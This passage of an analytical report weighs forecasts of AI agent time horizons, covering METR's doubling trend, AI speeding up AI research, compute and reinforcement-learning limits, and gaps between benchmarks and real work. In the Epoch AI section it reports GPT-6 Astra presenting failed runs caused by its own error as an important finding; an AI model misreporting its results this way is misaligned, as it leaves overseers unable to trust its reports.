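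$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

Doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if R&D compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if R&D compute also doubles. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

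Tadepalli's correction doesn't break the loop, because if faster researchers lead a company to buy more compute, AI is still causing the extra progress, though less directly. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of that acceleration happened because Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. This effect ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

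Agents can also help a company do more with the compute it already has. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gains may be smaller on a full training run than on this one test program, because specialists have usually optimized the full run already.

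Judgment may be a tighter limit. Agents are best at work with a clear goal and a checkable result, and METR's evidence of acceleration mostly concerns that kind of work. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what an ambiguous result means. If a tenth of a researcher's job stays at human speed, AI can speed up the whole job by at most ten times, even if the rest takes no time. By this simple calculation, Cotra's tenfold estimate would require AI to speed up at least nine tenths of the job.

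One reply is that running more experiments can partly make up for weaker judgment. A researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now they try far more ideas. AI judgment may also be improving. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, although only on tasks with checkable answers. AI can also start to speed up its own development before research is fully automated. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before that point.

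Whether the loop accelerates also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose an improvement in models multiplies researchers' effective labor by ten but makes the next improvement three times as hard. With fixed experiment compute, ten times the labor produces results 3.2 times as fast, which slightly outweighs the added difficulty, so progress speeds up. If the same improvement multiplied labor by only eight, results would come only 2.8 times as fast and progress would slow down. A small difference in these numbers, which nobody has measured well, therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

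METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest reply to all three objections, but outsiders can't check it because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### Putting dates on the speedup

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate coding and then AI research itself. One of the curves behind it had each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *D* months, the total time for that doubling and all later ones is a geometric series with a finite sum:

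$$D + 0.9D + 0.9^2D + \cdots = \frac{D}{1-0.9} = 10D$$

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, which is METR's central estimate, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and counts a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Horizon | Time at a steady 3.6 months each | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,280 hours | 18 months | 14.7 months |
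| 10 | 20 work years | 36 months | 23.4 months |
| 20 | 21,000 work years | 72 months | 31.6 months |
| 30 | 21 million work years | 108 months | 34.5 months |

Counting from November 2026, the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. The formula stops making sense at that date, which isn't a prediction. The fourteenth doubling would take less than a month and the forty-sixth less than a day, but developers need weeks or months to train a large model. No one could say what a task of 21 million work years is, or check that an agent had finished it. Small changes in the assumption also move the date a lot. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 72 months, and if each takes 20% less, after 18 months.

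Part of the case for superexponential curves is that an infinite time horizon has a sensible meaning. If an AI can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%. A superexponential curve reaches that point, unlike a steady exponential, but its shape gives no independent evidence of when AI will get there.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a model in which progress speeds up because AI automates AI research. In the model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, the judgment of which experiments to run, and each stage makes effective compute grow faster. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late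 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

At first the model used time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. The forecasters were dissatisfied with this because they couldn't say which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. In their next update, in mid-2026, they gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the first half of 2028.

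The full model gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier overall. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, without government limits. The forecasters added the time needed to retrain models with each new algorithm, which made very fast acceleration less likely. One forecaster thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. These forecasts came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Cotra thinks points to much shorter timelines.

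Thomas Kwa's simpler timelines model, published by METR in February 2026, makes more cautious assumptions and gives a later date, but it still projects that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It has far fewer parameters than the AI Futures Project's model and no separate stage for research taste. In Kwa's model, AI can do a larger share of AI research as effective compute grows, but limited compute for experiments holds back the gains.

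## The view that progress will slow

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow more slowly, mainly because compute is limited, which also holds back the gains in Kwa's model. They argue that horizons have grown because compute has, and that no company can keep multiplying its compute for long. A separate argument is that the fast pace since 2024 came from reinforcement learning when that training was still very cheap. If both arguments are right, the doubling time will return to about seven months and then get longer.

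### How horizons depend on compute

OpenAI's compute and the horizons of its models both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of the link between the two. A company uses some of its research compute to train models and some to run experiments. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which make the training compute go further. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon then grows at the rate

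$$\text{horizon growth} = \gamma\,(\text{growth in training compute} + r \times \text{growth in experimental compute})$$

The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and *r* measures how strongly algorithms respond to compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for *r* from earlier work on OpenAI. If both uses of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power *k* = γ(1 + *r*), or about 0.89. With *k* in place of α, the doubling-time formula from the step-by-step explanation, ln 2/(α ln *g*), gives just under seven months when compute grows fourfold a year (*g* = 4), close to the long-run trend. Halving the growth rate, ln *g*, reduces compute growth to twofold a year and lengthens the doubling time to about thirteen and a half months.

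In this model, better algorithms don't offset slower growth in compute, because they come from experiments that also need compute. When Whitfill and colleagues also counted researchers' labor, halving the growth of compute still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the model leaves out AI labor. It assumes that AIs doing research can't drive a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips, so it can't be used as evidence against such a loop.

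To test the link, Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but share a training method. A single power law explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95% after the researchers corrected for the larger models having too little training text for their size. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because the trend levels off somewhat for the largest models and they had only two families.

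The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delays are greater for longer horizons and higher success rates because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the leveling off may suggest, the delays will be longer still.

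So far, horizons have grown faster than even the forecast that assumes no slowdown. On a seven-month trend that reaches a month in 2029, a one-week horizon would come no earlier than late 2027, but METR's results put GPT-6 Astra at about a week in 2026. This doesn't test the effect of the projected slowdown in compute, which hasn't started. It does show that something besides compute sped up the growth, because with *k* at 0.89, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year.

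### Money, chips and power

Actual growth has been much slower than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from higher spending.

The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

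After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep the total growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. In 2026 that spending was approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that compute scaling is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". But it doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

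The supply of new chips is already growing more slowly. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this further slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

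Longer training runs are another source of growth that will run out. Epoch AI finds that the time frontier models spend in training has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. It expects companies to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies made up the difference by using more chips at once.

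The table shows what the power law implies if growth in a company's compute slows from fourfold a year. It applies the same proportional change to METR's recent and long-run doubling times.

| New growth in compute per year | Basis for the figure | 3.6-month doubling time becomes | 6.4-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Growth of the world's total in 2025 | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
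| 2.5-fold | Growth in new chip capacity since 2024 | 5.4 months | 9.7 months |
| 2-fold | Half the previous growth rate | 7.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 1.49-fold | Better chips but no extra spending | 12.5 months | 22.4 months |

The first two rows show modest slowdowns, smaller than the disagreement among forecasters about the current rate. Doubling times would lengthen from the recent pace to a year or more only if spending were nearly flat.

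A shortage of data centers seems unlikely to slow progress in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast 50 gigawatts of new capacity that year in *Datacenters 2027*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. An investor they disagree with expected only about 25 gigawatts of new capacity, but they count more than 24 in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites. They warn that chips could be in short supply instead.

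The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its severity. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and the growth of compute halves in January 2028, so that progress that used to take one month then takes two. If the horizon had been doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 525 hours when the slowdown began, and the slowdown would delay a horizon of one work year (2,000 hours) from July 2028 to February 2029. If it had been doubling every 196 days, the long-run rate, it would be only about 170 hours, and the work-year horizon would be delayed from November 2029 to October 2031. The case for a long delay therefore depends on the recent fast pace ending before compute growth slows.

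### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The LessWrong post that put recent growth at tenfold a year also predicted that this pace wouldn't last. It attributed the pace to reinforcement learning, whose compute could grow very quickly while it was only a small part of a company's total. Once it became a sizable part, it could grow no faster than the company's total compute. The post's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027. Models would still keep their earlier gains, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

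Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) had made a more detailed case about costs a few months earlier. It compared reinforcement learning with inference scaling, which means letting a finished model work longer on each problem. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference.

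This was still good value at first, because companies spent so little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table below follows Ord's reasoning. Each row multiplies spending on reinforcement learning by ten, which should produce the same improvement each time, but the effect on the total cost differs greatly from row to row.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Cost of the next tenfold increase |
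|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | Total rises 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.1 | Total rises 1.8-fold |
| Equal | 2 | Total rises 5.5-fold |
| 10 times as much | 11 | Total rises 9.2-fold |

A chart that xAI published in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind, and that companies might be able to afford one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended. Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could pay for. That would leave inference scaling, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

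The cost calculation is hard to dispute once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. The estimate of how much each increase improves performance is weaker, because it comes mostly from one company's charts, some with the compute figures removed, and from scores on short mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning may help more on long tasks, where it can teach an agent to notice and correct its mistakes. The millionfold figure also combines several rough conversions between kinds of compute.

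By late 2026 the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared. Kinniment and colleagues published their estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time 13 months after Ord's essay, and the top of its interval, 4.9 months, is well below seven months. The horizon METR measured on its new tasks was also about twice what Cotra had calculated from the pace of 2019 to 2025. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index didn't slow either. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had come out two months earlier. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months.

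The LessWrong forecast allowed until 2027 for progress to return fully to the old rate, so it could still prove right. But agents' improvement did not slow within a year of Ord's essay, so anyone who read the essay as predicting that was wrong. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than Ord thought, or companies found gains elsewhere.

### What could make up for slower growth in compute

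Better algorithms could partly offset a slowdown in compute. From the growth of horizons and training compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have multiplied the value of compute about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would reduce the growth of effective compute from 14-fold to 7-fold, and horizons would take only 36% longer to double. In their own model, horizons take twice as long to double, because algorithmic progress slows too. The disagreement is over whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without ever larger experiments. Frontier companies have not yet gone through a long slowdown in compute, so past data can't settle it.

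Efficiency gains also weaken Ord's point about inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies mainly that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast, so a task that is expensive to run today may soon be cheap. Hardware is helping too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be far outpacing supply. Paying customers finance new chips, but they also compete with researchers for the existing ones.

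A new kind of training could provide another boost like the one from reinforcement learning. This is plausible because companies have changed their methods several times since GPT-2. Larger models may also bring further gains. Claude Mythos Preview, from a larger class of model, was months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend in 2026, although Ord wrote that the scaling of pre-training had stalled. Forecasters can't tell from this when the next boost will arrive. The index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning, compared with 14 since reasoning models appeared, which gives some idea of how much slower progress could be between boosts.

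The strongest reply to this view in 2026 is that AI now does much of the research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites company figures showing that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

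Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that AI research suits current models because much of it involves trying many ideas and keeping whatever works. That undermines the assumption that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. But the OpenAI figures show that AI labor also uses compute. An agent that costs $7,000 a day uses compute that could have gone into training or experiments, so it relieves a shortage of researchers more than a shortage of compute.

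Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can get around this limit for long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. They disagreed mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems use a fixed pool of compute so much more efficiently that they produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance of this in the next three years above 50%, while Erdil put it at 10% to 20% because he thinks the existing evidence doesn't justify more.

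Erdil still expects agents to keep improving. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Full automation is also much harder to reach than a long horizon on software tasks, so someone could accept Erdil's date for it and still expect a work-year horizon before 2030.

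### How soon a slowdown would show

If slower growth in compute causes the slowdown, the first signs will appear in data center construction and chip orders. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies must start around the end of 2026 to have one ready by the end of 2028. A sharp drop in new projects during 2027 would point to slower growth in compute around 2029. If the cause is instead the end of cheap reinforcement learning, there would be no such warning, and growth in horizons and the capabilities index would slow while compute kept growing.

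The test on METR's chart is whether new models' time horizons double every 3.6 months or every seven months. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the two rates give these horizons.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 190 hours | 90 hours | 2.1 |
| November 2027 | 400 hours | 130 hours | 3.1 |
| July 2028 | 1,900 hours | 290 hours | 6.5 |

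METR's interval for GPT-5 extended about a factor of two on either side of its middle, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended about a factor of 3.5. The two rates would become distinguishable around July 2027 if the intervals were as wide as GPT-5's, or around January 2028 if they were as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

One disappointing model wouldn't be enough to show a slowdown, since a company may hold back its best model or have a bad year. A doubling time fitted to several models released after November 2026 would be more convincing, if its interval were entirely above 4.9 months. The fit should use a single set of tasks, since changing the tasks can change the doubling time. The set also needs plenty of tasks that the best models still fail, or the curve will flatten because too few unsolved tasks remain.

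## The view that the trend says little about real work

Some critics accept METR's curve but doubt that it is a good guide to ordinary jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Real work often has goals that nobody has fully spelled out, depends on other people, and produces results that only an expert can judge. Horizons on the benchmark could therefore keep doubling while agents remain unable to do most of what an employer wants.

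These critics mainly object to how people use the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people who share it often imply, or state, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion could be wrong in two ways. Horizons on real work might be much shorter than on the benchmark but grow just as fast, so agents would reach any given ability after a fixed delay. Or they might grow more slowly, so the delay would get longer every year. The evidence from 2026 is strong that horizons are shorter on real work, but weak that they are growing more slowly.

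### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI can observe the tasks its own researchers give to agents, so its data is some of the most direct evidence available. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to assess researchers' sessions with coding agents. For each session, the classifier estimates how long a person would have needed for the task and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

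OpenAI then used an updated method in November to estimate how often agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With METR's usual slope of 0.6, these rates imply a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes in March and about two and a half hours in October. METR's November results put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 hours, 16 times the October figure. The frontier horizon on METR's tasks passed two and a half hours between April and August 2025, so in October delegated work at OpenAI was 14 to 18 months behind the benchmark.

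Part of that gap may come from how each organization counts hours. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and on METR's code such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who already knows the company's code, a two-hour task on OpenAI's scale would be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's. That could account for most of the 16-fold gap. OpenAI describes its figure only as the time a human would take, so the size of the correction is unclear. The correction also doesn't matter to employers, because most of their staff already know the code.

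Success also varies with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). If the tasks were equally long, this 11-fold difference in the odds of success would correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon on METR's curve, as large as the gap between OpenAI's delegated work and METR's benchmark.

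The order of the two is surprising, because agents are supposed to be best at programming. Code for serving models is easier to test than many kinds of research, but it has to work inside a large, specialized system, and it may have to be fast as well as correct. How well agents do evidently depends on more than whether a program can check the result.

Success without help is also a demanding standard. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent and gets a day's work in return has gained a lot, but the task doesn't count as a success in the November figures. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. This fits with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks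 only because the intern works under human direction.

### Naam's comparison at 80% success

The gap looks larger at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters would expect from benchmarks. Naam derives the expected horizons from estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR time horizon. The expected horizon is 33 times the one at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

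Naam also gives an expected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply actual horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios correspond to expected horizons of between six and seven hours.

The essay responds to the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. These objections affect the result by very different amounts.

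The choice of the ECI hardly affects the lower ratios. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and the 80% horizon on METR's curve is about a fifth of that, or eight hours. That is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so direct measurement gives a similar gap. But the choice does affect the frontier figure. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of over 130 hours, more than three times what METR found for GPT-6 Astra in November, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high.

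Anthropic's lead is too small to explain the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 was about four months ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, and the time horizon doubles roughly once in that time. Even if Anthropic's agents did two or three times as well as OpenAI's on real tasks, most of a 33-fold gap would remain.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison, especially at 80% success. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find an effect that isn't there. If a fifth of all requests were like this, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them, and every agent would have an 80% horizon of zero, however capable it was. METR checks and repairs its tasks, so fewer of them are impossible.

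By a rough calculation, impossible tasks could explain a good part of Naam's 33-fold gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. A curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. If a fifth of the tasks in each band were impossible, agents would have completed 57.5% of the possible two- to four-hour tasks and about 44% of the longer ones. Their 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 44 minutes, which would reduce the gap to about 12-fold.

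Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures for March and October show the same pattern if each month has its own slope instead of METR's usual 0.6.

| Horizon fitted to OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
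| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The horizons diverge because success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Agents had improved a lot on long tasks, but the flatter curve implies much less improvement on short ones. If that is right, agents' capability is improving faster than their reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to stop checking their work.

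However, these 80% horizons are about a quarter of an hour long and are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more. The curve would also flatten if the share of impossible requests rose or the classifier made more mistakes. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data, and it doubled about every five months on this fit, or every 3.6 months with METR's slope.

### Code that passes the tests

One reason for a gap between benchmark scores and real work is that automatic tests check only part of what people want. In March 2026, METR published a study of this problem in software using SWE-bench Verified, which counts a bug in an open-source project as fixed if the new code passes the project's tests. METR asked maintainers, who look after such projects, whether they would accept the agents' fixes.

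Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes, according to a summary on daily.dev. They didn't know which changes came from people. METR sent them only changes that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected. This could have undercounted the agents' good changes if the tests often failed good code, so METR had maintainers look at a small sample of failed changes. They found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 bugs.

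On average, the share of changes that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. Maintainers rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the main problem, and others were simply badly written.

METR also had maintainers review human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, and they approved only 68% of them, LeadDev reports. METR used that rate to adjust the agents' results. Even after this correction, agents did only about half as well as their benchmark scores suggested.

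METR also converted the results into time horizons. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was graded with tests and about eight minutes when it was graded by maintainers. That is a sixfold gap, or a little over two and a half doublings. Both figures are unstable, because most of the bugs take people a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate.

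The study is better evidence of how good agents' work is than of how fast it is improving. METR found signs that the work was improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but it considered this a weaker finding. Among Anthropic's models, the main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that more of the failures were due to poor code and fewer to failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. So agents were also getting better at the part of the job that tests don't measure, though perhaps later than they got better at passing tests.

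All these models date from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the agents of late 2026. The comparison was also harsh because the agents could not use comments on a rejected change to try again, as contributors to open-source projects usually do. Agents that could do this would have more of their work accepted.

### Work that depends on judgment

Some work has no tests to pass. METR's November update included such tasks because they are important for automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

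Designing evaluations is skilled work that METR's staff do all the time, so they were qualified judges, though they were also judging potential competition for their own jobs. The result puts an upper limit on what agents could do at that date. It is less useful for measuring progress, because hopeless designs and nearly adequate ones would both score zero. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

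OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints about their agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" they produced. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal part of researchers' use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that OpenAI described people as still central to AI development.

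But this may be changing quickly. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the interviewees credited people, according to The Rundown AI. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for pre-training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are impressions from interviews, and helping to generate an idea is less than coming up with it, but the two models came out only a few months apart.

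### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested agents on a wider range of office work by giving them its own staff's work. In February, Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October. Six leading models attempted tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the context they needed and use the same kinds of tools as the staff.

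For each task, Epoch AI listed the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

That doesn't mean agents could do 65% of the work, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

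An error of judgment can ruin otherwise competent work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and the report was complete might well have passed the work.

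Agents' usefulness can therefore rise in jumps. When an agent scores 65% on a task, someone has to find and correct its mistakes, which may take nearly as long as doing the work. Once it reliably meets the full standard, people can hand the task over. This had already happened with basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and dropped it from the trial. Dropping tasks that agents can do also keeps the average score down, so the trial will understate progress if Epoch AI keeps doing so.

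A second round in November gave a mixed result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. This 17-point gap supports the critics, because the two models have about the same ECI and would have been expected to tie. But Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 17 points more than Claude Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier. If the tasks were comparable, that is very fast progress on the kind of work that critics say benchmarks miss.

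### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closest to measuring whether agents can do a job that someone would pay for. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and an agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

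For a year, people who doubted the benchmarks could point to this result. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article cited the 2.5% as a starker version of Epoch AI's finding. The reader also listed the main reasons for failure, which were work below a professional standard (45.6% of failures) and incomplete or malformed work (35.7%). The next day, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, in a table that lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

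An agent that does 41% of projects well enough still fails at most of them, and a client may not know in advance which ones. But the rise from about 2.5% to 41% is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on benchmarks doesn't carry over to paid work. Many of the early failures were unfinished or unusable files, which may have been among the easiest problems to fix. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and developers may train their models on similar projects, but neither is likely to explain such a large increase.

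### Level and rate

Several independent sources provide evidence of a gap in level. On delegated research, agents' 50% horizon was about a sixteenth of METR's figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about a sixth as long by the maintainers' standard as by the tests. The gaps differ in size because the kinds of work and the standards differ, so there is no single number by which to divide a METR horizon to get the horizon on real work. Computer use shows a gap too, and on live websites agents face obstacles unrelated to their ability.

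To compare rates, it helps to work out what METR's trend would predict for a fixed group of tasks. When the horizon doubles and the slope of the curve is 0.6, the odds of success on any given task rise by a factor of e^0.6, or 1.82. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the odds after *m* months have risen by

$$e^{0.6\,m/D}$$

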